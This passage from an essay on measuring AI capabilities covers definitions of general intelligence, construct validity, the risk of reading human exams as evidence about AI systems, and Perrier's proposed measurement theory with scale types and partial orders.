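| Learning unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people | Tasks that the system can't have practised | Met for one kind of computer game, open for other tasks |
| Doing most economically valuable work better than people | Unaided performance in real jobs | Not shown, since OpenAI's agents still needed help with many of its own research tasks |
| Thinking by processes like those of people | The system's internal workings | No score can decide it |

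The second definition is close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) discusses the third, which some cognitive scientists and neuroscientists favour. Some supporters of the third definition also require consciousness, so under their version people can't agree on whether a system is generally intelligent until they agree on whether it is conscious. The paper treats this as a difficulty because nobody can measure consciousness directly. It also warns against calling a system's behaviour "mimicry" at the outset, since that assumes the system only imitates.

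### Whether a test measures what its name says

Even people who agree on a definition need a test that measures the property they defined. Psychologists say that such a test has construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Since researchers can't measure the trait directly, they check the scores against a network of predictions. For example, scores on a reasoning test should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and should depend much less on reading speed.

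Astra's lower scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, probably reflected how well it kept notes. Someone who read only the test's name would have thought the scores measured its ability to learn new games.

Tests designed for people may also mislead when given to AI systems. A law examination covers only a small sample of what a lawyer needs to know, but it works because people who can answer its questions can usually do much else. The same score may mean something different for a model trained on thousands of old examination papers. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which is one reason psychologists speak of general intelligence. Evaluators can't assume that the abilities of AI systems are correlated in the same way. For instance, AI systems have succeeded at research-level mathematics without becoming able to design evaluations that METR finds useful.

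### A measurement theory for AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes that evaluators adopt the kind of formal theory that other sciences use to define what their numbers mean. For every measurement, evaluators would state which systems it covers, what kind of numbers it uses, how it assigns those numbers to systems, and which changes to the numbers would preserve their meaning.

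The type of scale a measurement uses determines what arithmetic makes sense. Training time has a true zero, so one model can take twice as long to train as another. A leaderboard may establish only an order, and then its scores can be changed in any way that preserves that order. Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two tests, and model B scores 55 on both. A's average is 60 and B's is 55. If the first test shows only which model is better, A's 90 could just as well be 70, which is still above 55. A's average would then be 50, and B would lead. An average of such scores is therefore no evidence that either model is more capable overall.

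A single scale of capability also requires that any two systems be comparable. A and B each win one test, so they can't be compared without a reason to weigh one test against the other. Perrier suggests using partial orders or several dimensions in such cases. Evaluators would then publish a profile of abilities, and a question such as "is this model more intelligent than a person?" might have no answer until someone said which abilities mattered and how much.

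Perrier also defines an "AI observable", a function that assigns a number to every possible state of a system. As in Mahran's theory, two states that no instrument can tell apart must get the same number. Perrier argues that vague notions such as understanding or consciousness must take this form before anyone can use them to compare systems, and that researchers could make progress without a final definition.

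This would make results repeatable, but it wouldn't guarantee that they measure the right thing. We can observe how many words a model writes per minute, but calling that number "consciousness" wouldn't show whether the model is conscious. A strict operationalist can't raise this objection, because they hold that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Perrier takes a more realist position. On this view, stable underlying attributes exist, and a measurement that gives consistent results and predictions is evidence of having captured one.

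By that standard, general intelligence is the most likely of the three properties to get an agreed test. If one score predicted how well many different systems would do on tasks unlike those used to calculate it, researchers would have good reason to treat it as a measure of something general. If no score did, they could drop the single label and report separate abilities, or agree on a definition for a particular law or contract. Perrier's proposal is still an outline and doesn't include a worked-out evaluation of a real system.
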